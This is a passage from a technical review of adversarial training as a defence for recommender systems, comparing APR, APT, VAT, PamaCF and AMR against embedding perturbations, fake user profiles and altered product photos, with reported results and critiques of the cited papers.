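APR raised the hit ratio on clean data from 0.507 to 0.576 on Gowalla, from 0.172 to 0.189 on Yelp and from 0.340 to 0.360 on Pinterest. Its average gain over BPR across all measures was 11.2%. Longer vectors cannot explain this gain in accuracy. He and colleagues also trained the BPR models for another 1,000 epochs, to match APR's additional training, and saw little improvement. The gain was larger for models with more embedding dimensions, which overfit more easily, and an APR model with 32 dimensions beat a BPR model with 64 on all three datasets.

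### Perturbations computed in many steps

A defence trained on FGSM may do badly against an attack that searches better for harmful perturbations. Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings*, tested this with PGD and the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random starting point. They trained BPR and APR models on two datasets of about a million interactions each, one from the music service Last.fm and one from MovieLens, and measured NDCG on top-10 lists. The PGD column is an average over runs with different numbers of steps.

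| Dataset and model | No perturbation | FGSM, ε = 0.5 | PGD, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last.fm, BPR | 0.2033 | 0.1216 (−40%) | 0.0100 (−95%) |
| Last.fm, APR | 0.2421 | 0.2147 (−11%) | 0.1030 (−57%) |
| MovieLens, BPR | 0.0447 | 0.0368 (−18%) | 0.0172 (−62%) |
| MovieLens, APR | 0.0462 | 0.0419 (−9%) | 0.0231 (−50%) |

APR roughly halved the damage from FGSM on MovieLens and reduced it by more on Last.fm. It helped much less against PGD, and the defended model lost half its accuracy on MovieLens. The undefended Last.fm model did about as badly as random recommendation after 25 attack steps. PGD and the basic iterative method gave almost the same results, so PGD's random starting point made little difference.

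However, the comparison between FGSM and PGD is less even than their shared $\varepsilon$ suggests. Anelli and colleagues define the FGSM perturbation to have length $\varepsilon$. Each iterative step has length $\varepsilon/4$, and the only limit on the total perturbation is that no single number in an embedding may move by more than $\varepsilon$. If the steps point in similar directions, 25 of them can add up to a perturbation of length 6.25$\varepsilon$.

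This also affects their main finding, that the iterative methods need only a fifth of the budget. They found that 25 steps with $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 did about as much damage as one FGSM step with $\varepsilon$ = 0.5. But 25 steps of 0.025 can add up to 0.625, which is slightly longer than the single step. Much of the apparent advantage of iteration could therefore come from this extra length, and an experiment that capped both attacks by $L_2$ length would show whether it does. Under either explanation, APR's protection weakens when the perturbation goes beyond what the model trained on. He and colleagues' results at $\varepsilon$ = 2 also support this conclusion.

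Sparse data made undefended models more vulnerable to attack. On subsets of MovieLens, PGD lowered their NDCG by 43.8% when about 5% of the user–item table was filled and by 28.9% when about 14% was. Density mattered much less for the APR models.

### What robust embeddings protect against

The perturbation in APR is a training device. Anelli and colleagues state that it doesn't represent an intruder who changes a model's parameters, and suggest that it could represent the shifts that occur when new users and products join the system. But nobody chooses those shifts to do maximum harm, so they probably resemble random perturbations more closely, and random perturbations reduced the undefended Gowalla model's NDCG by only 1.6%.

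He and colleagues describe research on fake profiles as "orthogonal" to their own. They aimed to stop the model from overfitting, and they treat fragile embeddings as a symptom of overfitting.

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues go further and present APR's perturbations as simulations of malicious attacks. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* that fake profiles harm a recommender mainly by changing the embeddings it learns, so a model that tolerates changed embeddings should tolerate fake profiles.

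This argument has two problems. First, the training data includes the fake clicks. APR trains the model to rank the chosen item above the other one even under perturbation, for the fake accounts' triples as well as for real ones. The model may therefore fit the attacker's preferences more firmly. Second, APR searches for the perturbation that most increases the total loss over the sampled triples, whereas an attacker usually wants to promote one item, which may barely affect that total. We therefore can't tell from $\varepsilon$ alone how many fake accounts a model will withstand.

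Zhang and colleagues tested APR in 2024, with mixed results. They used items that were in nobody's top 50 before the attack and measured how many genuine users saw them there afterwards. On Yelp, APR reduced this number under all four attacks. On Gowalla, it cut the success of an optimised attack called DP by 83%. On MIND, a dataset of news reading, a plain random attack was 2.6 times as successful against the APR model as against the undefended one, a difference well outside the reported spread between runs. APR can help against fake profiles, but a good score on the embedding test isn't enough to predict which attacks it will stop.

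The case for APR as a regulariser, meaning a method that reduces overfitting, is stronger. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free*, explain the gain in accuracy by splitting the perturbed loss into two parts:

$$\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(\Theta+\Delta) = L(\Theta) + \Big[\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(\Theta+\Delta)-L(\Theta)\Big]$$

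The bracketed term measures how steeply the loss rises around the current parameters. For small perturbations, it is roughly $\varepsilon$ times the length of the gradient. Training therefore favours parameters surrounded by others that work nearly as well, and such "flat" solutions tend to perform better on new data. In experiments on MovieLens, Gowalla, Yelp and Amazon books, APR raised recall in the top 10 by 8% to 16% over BPR.

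For a simplified recommender with a single item, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that one epoch of adversarial training leaves a lower error than one epoch of ordinary training after the same pre-training. This holds with or without fake users, provided that $\varepsilon$ stays below a limit. Part of the advantage may come from faster training, since with $\varepsilon$ = 0 the extra term would repeat the ordinary loss and make every update $1+\lambda$ times as large. Faster training doesn't explain the original results, though, because the BPR models there had almost stopped improving.

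A gain in accuracy does not indicate protection against attacks either. Chen and colleagues designed SharpCF, a substitute for APR that also seeks flat solutions but needs less computation. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on Gowalla, it matched APR's recall on clean data. But the DP attack was about 50% more successful against SharpCF than against the undefended model, while APR almost stopped the same attack. On Yelp, SharpCF barely changed the success of any of the four attacks.

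Embeddings can be made robust without adversarial training. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) replaces the usual penalty on large parameters with one that concentrates on the largest user embeddings, and reports smaller losses on He and colleagues' test under moderate and large perturbations. In *Directional Adversarial Training for Recommender Systems*, Xu, Chen and colleagues accept adversarial training but object that APR's perturbations don't take into account which users and items behave alike.

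Other work applies perturbations closer to the data that an attacker controls. *Adversarial Training Towards Robust* (2018) trains recommenders that use images. *Band Together* (2026) perturbs embeddings computed from both images and text, and treats every item as one that a seller might try to promote.

### Choosing the budget and the weight

He et al. got good results on all three datasets with $\varepsilon$ = 0.5 and $\lambda$ = 1, so these are reasonable starting values for a matrix-factorisation model already trained with BPR. The budget $\varepsilon$ matters more than the weight $\lambda$. With $\varepsilon$ below about 0.1, the model behaved almost like plain BPR, and above 1 its accuracy fell sharply. A model with much shorter embedding vectors than theirs would need a smaller $\varepsilon$, so the average vector length is worth checking before copying the setting.

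Deldjoo and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, but experiments with APR don't show the expected loss of accuracy. He and colleagues found that accuracy rose until $\lambda$ reached 1 and then stayed level up to 1,000. Chen and colleagues saw gains up to a $\lambda$ of about 100. When they then removed the ordinary loss completely, the difference was not statistically significant. The optimiser may matter, because He and colleagues used Adagrad, which rescales each update by the size of past gradients. With plain gradient descent, $\lambda$ = 100 would also make the updates roughly 100 times as large, so the learning rate would have to be lower.

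A developer can detect most bad settings by tracking a few figures after the switch from BPR to APR:

- If validation accuracy falls soon after the switch, $\varepsilon$ is probably too large. It may also help to check whether the average perturbed loss stays above 0.69, the value for two equal scores, because the model is then failing to keep many pairs in order.
- If neither clean accuracy nor accuracy under perturbation differs from the BPR model's, $\varepsilon$ is probably too small.
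- If the embeddings keep growing while clean accuracy stands still, some of the apparent robustness is probably just scale.
- If average accuracy rises but users with short vectors get worse recommendations, the budget is too large for them.

The last problem appears in the work of Zhang and colleagues (2024), who increased $\varepsilon$ for individual Gowalla users. Each user's recommendations improved up to a certain point and then deteriorated sharply, and their theory predicts that this point comes earlier for shorter vectors. Their method, PamaCF, therefore gives each user a separate $\varepsilon$. The limit on $\varepsilon$ in their proof is too loose to replace tuning, since it would permit values up to 20 for vectors of length 1, a learning rate of 0.05 and $\lambda$ = 1.

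Tuning for accuracy alone can also hide a narrower range of recommendations. In the Last.fm experiment, the APR model recommended 3,847 different items, compared with 6,220 for BPR.

### Training time

Each APR update needs two forward and backward passes through the model, one to find the perturbation and one to update the parameters. Chen and colleagues timed this on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor:

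| Dataset | BPR, seconds per epoch | APR, seconds per epoch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 16.5 | 30.5 | 1.8 |
| Gowalla | 28.3 | 50.1 | 1.8 |
| Yelp | 45.8 | 88.6 | 1.9 |
| Amazon books | 127.8 | 230.1 | 1.8 |

Total training time depends on how long the adversarial phase lasts. On He and colleagues' schedule of 1,000 BPR epochs followed by 1,000 APR epochs, training would take about 2.8 times as long as the BPR phase alone. Strengthening the inner search to ten PGD steps per update would require about eleven passes instead of two.

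SharpCF avoids the second pass. It records the scores of the chosen items and penalises large changes from their values three epochs earlier, which slows learning enough to steer it away from steep solutions. An epoch took 17.1 seconds on MovieLens and 128.9 seconds on Amazon books, almost the same as BPR, and accuracy was higher than with APR on all four datasets. SharpCF is therefore the better choice for a developer who only wants better recommendations, but it performs poorly against fake profiles, so it can't replace a defence.

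Neither method slows down the finished recommender. The perturbations exist only during training, and the model afterwards computes the same dot products as before.

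## Adversarial training against fake user profiles

APR perturbs embeddings, but an attacker with fake accounts changes the data from which the model learns those embeddings. To address this mismatch, one method adds constructed profiles to the training data, which makes training more like a real poisoning attack. Two others still perturb embeddings, as APR does, but give each user a separate perturbation budget.

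### Adding profiles that help the model

Wu, Lian and colleagues (2021) proposed adversarial poisoning training, or APT, in *Fight Fire with Fire*. The operator of the recommender injects fake users too, but picks their interactions to lower the model's training loss. If $D$ is the existing data and $D^*$ is a set of $n^*$ constructed profiles, APT solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{D^*,\,|D^*|=n^*} L(D\cup D^*;\,\theta)$$

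APT alternates between choosing the profiles that should reduce the loss most and updating the model on the data with those profiles added. Both steps minimise the loss, so APT has no inner search for the worst case, despite its name. Retraining the model to test every candidate profile would take far too long, so Wu and colleagues estimate each profile's effect on the loss.

Adding helpful profiles can offset an attack. Suppose, as a simplification, that an item's position is the average of all accounts' contributions. If 100 genuine users contribute 1 each and 5 fake accounts contribute −3 each, the average falls from 1 to 85/105 ≈ 0.81. Adding five helpful profiles that contribute 3 each raises it to 100/110 ≈ 0.91.

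However, the operator doesn't know which accounts are fake, so the loss that guides the choice of profiles includes the attacker's clicks. This matters little for a popular item, whose genuine buyers far outnumber the fake ones. But an obscure item might have 10 genuine clicks and 300 fake ones, and profiles chosen to fit that data could reinforce the attack.

Wu and colleagues tested APT against five attacks on four datasets. They report that it improved robustness more than the alternatives they tried and raised clean accuracy in most cases. They also prove that APT raises an upper bound on robustness, but a higher bound doesn't guarantee that the model itself becomes more robust.

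### Why one budget does not suit every user

The second approach starts from the observation that an attack doesn't affect most users. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Shortest Plank*, trained recommenders on poisoned Gowalla data for 300 epochs and checked every 30 epochs whether any of the attacker's items had reached a user's top 50. Most users were never affected, and almost none were affected at all ten checks. Most of those affected at some point switched between affected and unaffected several times. Some of this switching may just reflect small changes in rank around position 50.

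They then compared the training loss of affected and unaffected users. Users with a low loss, whose behaviour the model fits well, were more likely to see the attacker's items. Their proposed explanation is that when a model learns a user's connections to other accounts in detail, it also learns the false ones that the fake accounts create.

This is a problem for APR, which uses the same budget for every user. Suppose Anna's vector is (2, 0) and Ben's is (0.4, 0). For each of them, the chosen item's vector minus the other item's is (1, 0), so the score gaps are 2 and 0.4. Suppose also that fake profiles would shift Anna's vector by 0.5 and leave Ben's alone. A budget of 0.2 is too small to prepare the model for Anna's shift. But a budget that is large enough, at least 0.5, exceeds the length of Ben's entire vector, so the worst perturbation reverses his preference between the two items.

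The effect on training is easy to calculate. BPR moves the chosen item along the user's vector by $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$ times that vector, multiplied by the learning rate. With $\lambda$ = 1 and only the user vector perturbed, Ben's chosen item moves as follows, before multiplying by the learning rate:

| Budget | Ben's perturbed vector | Movement from ordinary loss | Movement from perturbed loss | Total |
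|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain BPR) | – | 0.161 | – | 0.161 |
| 0.2 | (0.2, 0) | 0.161 | 0.090 | 0.251 |
| 0.7 | (−0.3, 0) | 0.161 | −0.172 | −0.012 |

Training with a budget of 0.7 moves the item slightly away from the user who chose it. Zhang and colleagues show a similar pattern in two real users. APR with a budget of 0.2 left the attacker's item in the list of the user whom the model fit well, while a budget of 0.7 removed it but worsened the other user's recommendations.

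### Sizing the budget by vulnerability

Vulnerability-aware adversarial training (VAT) gives well-fitted users larger perturbations. It follows APR's procedure but replaces the fixed perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ with $\rho\, g(u)$, where $\rho$ is the maximum for all users and $g(u)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the user's current loss. Because the loss changes during training, each user's limit does too.

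The formula in the paper does not match this description. With $L_u$ for the user's loss and $\bar L$ for the average loss, it reads

$$g(u)=\sigma\!\left(\left(\frac{L_u-\bar L}{\bar L}\right)^{-1}\right)$$

Anna's loss is 0.127 and Ben's is 0.513, so this formula gives Anna a budget of 0.16$\rho$ and Ben 0.84$\rho$, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues intend. It also jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 as a user's loss passes the average. Using $\sigma((\bar L-L_u)/\bar L)$ instead would give 0.65$\rho$ and 0.35$\rho$, which matches the text. The mistake may be only in the printed formula, but developers should check the released code before implementing VAT from the paper.

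On Gowalla, VAT worked best with $\lambda$ = 1 and $\rho$ around 0.6. A larger $\rho$ added little protection, and a very large $\lambda$ made training less stable.

### A theory of why perturbations help

The same group's other method, PamaCF, sets each user's budget by the length of that user's vector. Zhang and colleagues derived it from their theorem about a recommender with a single item. Each user either likes the item ($r=1$) or dislikes it ($r=-1$), and starts with a vector drawn at random around $r\bar u$, where $\bar u$ is a direction common to all users. The item's vector starts as the average of the users' vectors, with the signs of the dislikers' vectors reversed. The model predicts a like if the dot product of the user's and item's vectors is positive, and training minimises $-\sum r\,\gamma_u^\top\gamma_i$.

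Let $\eta$ be the learning rate and $s$ the standard deviation of the random differences between users. After some epochs of ordinary training, the theorem requires

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\min(\lVert\gamma_u\rVert,\lVert\bar u\rVert)}{\eta\lambda}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert\bar u\rVert\gg s$$

Under these conditions, a wrong prediction is less likely after an epoch of adversarial training than after an epoch of ordinary training. When the data includes fake users, the result also requires that no entry in their vectors exceed a fixed size.

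The proof compares the two updates of a user's vector. Ordinary training adds $\eta r\gamma_i$. Adversarial training produces

$$\gamma_u'=\left(1-\frac{\eta\lambda\varepsilon}{\lVert\gamma_u\rVert}\right)\gamma_u+\eta(1+\lambda)\,r\gamma_i$$

The perturbation shrinks the old vector, and the extra loss term lengthens the step towards an item the user likes (or away from one the user dislikes). Both changes help correct a wrong prediction. If the old vector points the wrong way, one adversarial update can correct an error $(1+\lambda)k$ times as large as an ordinary update can, where $k = 1/(1-\eta\lambda\varepsilon/\lVert\gamma_u\rVert)$.

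For a vector of length 1 with $\eta$ = 0.01, $\lambda$ = 1 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.5, $k$ is 1.005, so the total factor is 2.01, compared with 2 for ordinary training at twice the learning rate. Faster training therefore accounts for nearly all of the theorem's advantage at these settings.

The perturbation may matter more in a real recommender. Zhang and colleagues derive an approximate version of $k$ for models with many items, in which the shrinkage adds up over all the items a user has interacted with. For a Gowalla user with 34 interactions, the average, $k$ could reach about 1.2 at the same settings. However, they extend only the formula for $k$ to these models, not the proof that recommendations improve.

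### How far the assumptions hold

The theorem's biggest simplification is its use of a single item. Fake profiles succeed by lifting one item above others, but a model with one item has no ranking to manipulate. The condition $\lVert\bar u\rVert\gg s$ also divides users into two well-separated groups, while real tastes vary along many dimensions. The attacker in the theorem inserts vectors directly instead of clicks. The theorem's loss also falls at a constant rate as scores increase, whereas the BPR loss levels off once the chosen item is well ahead.

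The experiments in the same paper contradict a less obvious assumption, that every attack raises the error of genuine users' recommendations. On Yelp, the undefended model's recall was 3.76% on clean data and 3.87% under the DP attack, which still placed its items in some users' lists. Even a perfect proof about average error would therefore not show that adversarial training keeps an attacker's item out of the top 50.

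Two further theorems give a lower and an upper bound on how much the error falls from one epoch to the next. Both bounds rise with $\varepsilon$. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that each user should get the largest budget the conditions allow. But the lower bound is almost zero under the theorem's assumptions. With 100 users and $\lVert\bar u\rVert = 5s$, it is less than $10^{-500}$. A higher upper bound only means that a larger improvement is possible.

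The theory is more useful as a source of ideas for setting perturbation budgets than as an explanation of why perturbations stop fake profiles. Its most useful idea, that longer vectors tolerate larger perturbations, also follows from the example of Anna and Ben.

### Setting budgets by vector length

PamaCF gives user $u$ the budget

$$\varepsilon_u=\rho\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\gamma_u\rVert-m}{m}\right)$$

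where $m$ is the average length of all user vectors, updated during training. The same budget applies to the two item vectors in each of the user's triples.

Anna's and Ben's vectors have an average length of 1.2, so $\rho$ = 0.9 gives them budgets of 0.59 and 0.31. Anna's budget covers the shift of 0.5, while Ben's perturbed vector still points in the right direction. His chosen item now moves towards him by 0.21, compared with 0.16 under plain BPR. The corrected VAT formula would give almost the same budgets, 0.58 and 0.32, because the model fits the user with the longer vector better. The two methods will give different budgets to users with long vectors and high losses, such as people with strong but unusual tastes.

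PamaCF follows the theory only loosely. In the theorem, the largest safe budget is proportional to vector length, but Anna's vector is five times as long as Ben's and her budget is only about twice as large. Zhang and colleagues compress the range of budgets to avoid unstable training. The many-item formula also implies a smaller maximum budget for users with more interactions, which PamaCF does not account for.

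On Gowalla, values of $\rho$ between 0.7 and 0.9 gave the best results. Zhang and colleagues point out that these values are higher than the best $\varepsilon$ for APR, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable because a user with a vector of average length gets only half of $\rho$, or 0.45 when $\rho$ is 0.9.

### Results against four attacks

Neither paper compares VAT with PamaCF, but both report the same figures for the undefended and APR models, so their results can be combined in one table. In each experiment, the recommender used matrix factorisation, and the attacker added fake accounts equal to 1% of the users, promoted five items and had no access to the model. Random and bandwagon are hand-designed attacks from early research on shilling. In DP and Rev, the attacker chooses the fake profiles by optimisation. Each figure is the percentage of genuine users who had a target item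 in their top 50, averaged over the five items. Without an attack, every figure would be zero.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | APR | VAT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, random | 0.148 | 0.201 | 0.121 | 0.070 |
| Gowalla, bandwagon | 0.120 | 0.184 | 0.101 | 0.064 |
| Gowalla, DP | 0.201 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.021 |
| Gowalla, Rev | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.103 | 0.079 |
| Yelp, random | 0.035 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
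| Yelp, bandwagon | 0.073 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| Yelp, DP | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.142 | 0.135 |
| Yelp, Rev | 0.153 | 0.098 | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| MIND, random | 0.032 | 0.083 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| MIND, bandwagon | 0.169 | 0.068 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| MIND, DP | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The attacks reached few people even without a defence. On Gowalla, about 300 fake accounts running the random attack got each target item recommended to roughly 44 of the 29,858 users. PamaCF reduced this to about 21.

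VAT lowered attack success in all eleven tests, by 16% to 91%. The two smallest reductions, for the random and bandwagon attacks on Gowalla, are within the spread of the five runs and may be due to chance. PamaCF did at least as well as VAT in every test and cut attack success by 39% to nearly 100%. APR made three of the four Gowalla attacks more successful, although the spreads of the runs overlap there too.

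Zhang and colleagues compare PamaCF with the best alternative in each test, which is sometimes the undefended model. They report an average reduction of 44.92% in their introduction and 49.92% later. The eleven values in their main table average 48.9%.

Clean accuracy rose with every method. One paper labels the measure recall and the other hit ratio, but the figures for the shared models are identical, so it must be the same measure:

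| Dataset | No defence | APR | VAT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | 11.35% | 13.06% | 13.42% | 13.48% |
| Yelp | 3.76% | 4.09% | 4.11% | 4.18% |
| MIND | 1.20% | 1.22% | 1.26% | 1.30% |

As in the original APR experiments, a single budget didn't reduce average accuracy. The trade-off in the example affects individual users like Ben, whose losses may not show up in an average. Personal budgets improved APR's accuracy by only 0.4% to 7%, so the main reason to use them is better protection.

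The size of PamaCF's gain over the undefended model also depends on the measure. On clean Gowalla data, PamaCF raised recall by 19% and NDCG by 53%. But the undefended model's NDCG was higher under the DP attack (8.17%) than on clean data (7.16%). Fake profiles are unlikely to improve a recommender that much, so the clean baseline was probably undertrained or poorly tuned, and the 53% gain is likely too high.

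VAT and PamaCF also helped LightGCN, a recommender that passes information along the network of users and items. LightGCN was more vulnerable than matrix factorisation to some attacks. The Rev attack on Yelp got each target item recommended to 1.76% of users, or about 560 people, and VAT reduced this to 0.93%. On Gowalla, PamaCF cut the success of all four attacks by 50% to 77% and raised clean recall from 12.54% to 13.18%.

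PamaCF was less consistent when applied to NeurMF, which replaces the dot product with a neural network. It cut the bandwagon attack's success from 0.887% to 0.168%, but the Rev attack's success fell only from 0.210% to 0.186%, a difference well within the spread between runs.

### A test by researchers who design attacks

The people who develop a defence have every reason to tune it well, so results from other groups are valuable. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, tested APT and PamaCF on a MovieLens dataset with 6,014 users and 3,232 films. They did not test VAT. They used three existing attacks and a strengthened version of each, again with fake accounts equal to 1% of the users and five target items. The table shows the percentage of genuine users with at least one target film in their top 10, averaged over the three attacks:

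| Model and attacks | No defence | APT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPR, existing | 1.28 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| BPR, strengthened | 1.84 | 1.63 | 1.55 |
| LightGCN, existing | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.72 |
| LightGCN, strengthened | 2.56 | 2.40 | 2.14 |

In the individual tests, APT lowered the hit ratio by 2% to 15% and PamaCF by 3% to 19%. The reductions on Gowalla and Yelp were much larger, but the comparison is unfair because Xie and colleagues chose target films at random, so some users would have seen them anyway.

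Their results for RevAdv, which Zhang and colleagues call Rev, allow a rough correction. RevAdv raised the BPR model's hit ratio by 16%, to 1.25%, so the clean value was about 1.08%. APT lowered the ratio to 1.13% and PamaCF to 1.19%. If the defended models have the same clean value, APT removed about 70% of the attack's effect and PamaCF about 35%. In the earlier experiments, PamaCF removed 68% of the same attack's effect on Gowalla and 71% on Yelp.

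This correction is uncertain because Xie and colleagues don't report how often the defended models recommend the target films without an attack. They don't report clean accuracy for those models either, so the experiment doesn't show how much the protection reduces accuracy when there is no attack.

The strengthened attacks largely cancelled the benefit of the defences. In five of six comparisons, a model defended with PamaCF recommended the target films to more users under the strengthened attack than an undefended model did under the original attack.

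Xie and colleagues also tested attacks that promote popular films to women but not to men. They measured success by the difference between the two groups' hit ratios, which was 1.12 percentage points for the BPR model on clean data. RevAdv widened the difference to 1.53 points, while APT reduced it to 1.28 and PamaCF to 1.23. Under the strengthened version, the difference was 3.62 points without a defence, 2.79 with APT and 2.34 with PamaCF. Again assuming that the defence leaves the clean difference unchanged, PamaCF removed about three quarters of the original attack's effect but only half of the stronger one's.

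## Adversarial training against altered product images

A seller who alters a product photo changes the features that the extractor computes from it, whereas fake profiles change the interaction data. Developers can apply adversarial training to the recommender, so that it tolerates changes in these features, or to the extractor, so that it computes nearly the same features from an altered photo as from the original.

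### Training the recommender on altered features

*Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2018) presents Adversarial Multimedia Recommendation (AMR), which applies adversarial training to the recommender. In the paper's motivating example, from Pinterest, a pixel perturbation with $\varepsilon$ = 0.007 stopped VBPR from ranking an image that a user had saved above three that the user had not saved. This can happen because the feature extractor turns a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the features, or because the recommender turns a small change in the features into a large change in the score. AMR addresses only the second cause.

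Tang and colleagues considered perturbing the pixels but rejected the idea. They would have had to train the extractor together with the recommender, and sparse interaction data can easily lead such a large network to overfit. Computing each perturbation would also require a pass back through the whole extractor. AMR therefore adds the perturbation $\Delta_i$ to the finished feature vector:

$$\hat{x}'_{ui} = \gamma_u^{\top}\big(\gamma_i + E(f_i+\Delta_i)\big), \qquad \lVert\Delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

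The rest of the procedure follows APR, starting from a trained VBPR model. Training updates the user vector, the item vectors and the matrix $E$, but not the extractor.

Because the score is linear in the features, the worst case for a single triple has an exact formula. The perturbations lower the chosen item's score and raise the other item's score by the same amount, so the gap between them becomes

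$$\text{gap}' = \text{gap} - 2\varepsilon\lVert E^{\top}\gamma_u\rVert$$

The length $\lVert E^{\top}\gamma_u\rVert$ measures how strongly a user's scores depend on photos. With a gap of 0.5 and a perturbation budget of 1, the gap shrinks to 0.1 for a user whose length is 0.2, but becomes −0.3 for a user whose length is 0.4, which flips the order. Training can reduce the perturbed loss by widening the ordinary gaps or by making scores depend less on photos. The formula also means that AMR already finds the worst perturbation of a given size for a single triple, so a multi-step attack on that triple would not improve the inner search.

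Tang and colleagues tested AMR on a small Pinterest dataset and on Amazon womenswear, with ResNet-50 as the extractor. The table shows the relative change in NDCG when they perturbed the features of the trained models:

| Dataset and model | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest, VBPR | −4.2% | −11.9% | −31.8% |
| Pinterest, AMR | −2.6% | −6.2% | −18.4% |
| Amazon, VBPR | −8.7% | −30.4% | −67.7% |
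| Amazon, AMR | −1.4% | −5.3% | −20.2% |

AMR helped more on Amazon, possibly because of the size of the perturbations used in training. The best training value of $\varepsilon$ was 1 on Amazon and 0.1 on Pinterest, so only the Pinterest test used perturbations larger than those in training.

On clean data, AMR raised the hit ratio in the top 10 from 0.183 to 0.203 on Pinterest and from 0.175 to 0.186 on Amazon. Training VBPR for longer did not produce a similar gain. On Pinterest, the hit ratio rose by 74% for items with no interactions in the training data and by 6% for the rest, which fits the idea that AMR makes better use of photos. However, these figures come from ranking each test item against 999 random ones. In the Amazon catalogue of 299,555 items, ranking in the sampled top 10 roughly corresponds to ranking in the true top 2,700, so shoppers may not see the Amazon gain.

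AMR is also harder to tune than APR, which kept its accuracy with $\lambda$ as high as 1,000. AMR's accuracy fell significantly once $\lambda$ passed 1 on Pinterest and 0.1 on Amazon.

### Training the extractor on altered photos

The extractor is an image classifier, so developers can use the procedure of Mądry and colleagues directly:

1. Take a batch of labelled photographs.
2. Use PGD to find a perturbation within the budget that makes the network misclassify each one.
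3. Update the network's weights so that it classifies the perturbed photographs correctly.
4. After training, use the output of one of the last layers as the feature vector.

With ten PGD steps, each update takes about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one. "Free" adversarial training avoids most of this extra computation by using the gradients from each backward pass to update both the network's weights and the perturbation to the image's pixels. It repeats this $m$ times on the same batch, so the perturbation builds up over several steps. Anelli and colleagues describe free training as 3 to 30 times faster than the standard procedure.

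| | AMR | Standard training of the extractor | Free training of the extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the perturbation changes | Feature vector | Pixels | Pixels |
| What training updates | User and item vectors, $E$ | Extractor weights | Extractor weights |
| Cost | About three times VBPR's time per epoch | About 11 passes per update with ten PGD steps | One pass per update |
| When the developer pays it | Every time the recommender is retrained | Once per extractor | Once per extractor |

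A shop may not need to train its own extractor. Anelli and colleagues used ready-made versions of ResNet-50 that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a budget of 4/255. A shop that does the same only has to recompute its catalogue's features and retrain the recommender once. Neither defence slows down the finished system.

However, robust extractors are limited because they are trained to keep a photo's predicted class stable, and a recommender doesn't use the class.

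### Misclassified photos and promoted sandals

Anelli and colleagues tested robust extractors with the sandal attack on Amazon menswear, retraining the recommender on the altered photos each time. In similar attacks, they disguised jerseys and T-shirts as bras on Amazon womenswear, and suits as trench coats on the second-hand marketplace Tradesy.

The table shows the menswear results for VBPR. "Robust" refers to the extractor with standard adversarial training. Feature loss is the mean squared change in the features of the altered photos, in thousandths. The last two columns give the category hit ratio as the average number of sandals in a list of 20.

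| Attack | Photos misclassified, ordinary | Photos misclassified, robust | Feature loss, ordinary | Feature loss, robust | Sandals, ordinary | Sandals, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 0.635 | 0.303 |
| FGSM, 4/255 | 65% | 18% | 14.1 | 0.03 | 0.567 | 0.603 |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 87% | 24% | 36.3 | 0.27 | 0.605 | 0.588 |
| PGD, 4/255 | 97% | 18% | 36.9 | 0.03 | 1.094 | 0.621 |
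| PGD, 8/255 | 100% | 24% | 135.0 | 0.28 | 1.574 | 0.625 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 89% | 48% | 20.5 | 2.80 | 0.597 | 0.665 |

Adversarial training worked well as a defence for an image classifier. PGD at 8/255 fooled the ordinary extractor every time but the robust one only 24% of the time, even though the perturbation limit was twice the one used in training. On womenswear, the rate fell from 100% to 4%. The Carlini–Wagner attack was more successful than PGD against the robust extractor, probably because it doesn't limit the perturbation to a fixed size.

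Making the ordinary extractor misclassify photos did not necessarily promote the sandals. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 89% of the photos, yet sandals took slightly fewer places than before. PGD at 8/255 had only a slightly higher success rate but more than doubled the number of places sandals took. Anelli and colleagues conclude that feature loss is a better guide to the harm than the share of misclassified photos.

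VBPR multiplies the feature vector by $E$ and does not use the class. When a photo's features change from $f_i$ to $f_i'$, a trained model's score for the item changes by $\gamma_u^{\top}E(f_i'-f_i)$. Suppose a typical sandal has features (3, 0), a typical running shoe has (0, 3), and the classifier picks the class with the larger number. One attack changes a sandal's features to (1.4, 1.6) and another changes them to (0, 3). Both make the classifier label the sandal a running shoe. But for a user whose score is the second number minus the first, the sandal's score rises from −3 to 0.2 under the first attack and to 3 under the second. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between classes, so it tends to produce the smaller increase, while PGD can move the features much further.

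Feature loss is still an imperfect guide, because it measures how far the features move but not in which direction. Across the five attacks on the ordinary extractor, feature loss has a correlation of 0.91 with the number of sandals, compared with 0.72 for the share of misclassified photos. But FGSM at 8/255 and PGD at 4/255 changed the features by almost the same amount, and only PGD promoted the sandals. FGSM's single step probably moved many photos away from the sandals without bringing them close to the running shoes. Operators could predict the harm better by measuring the change in the recommender's scores directly.

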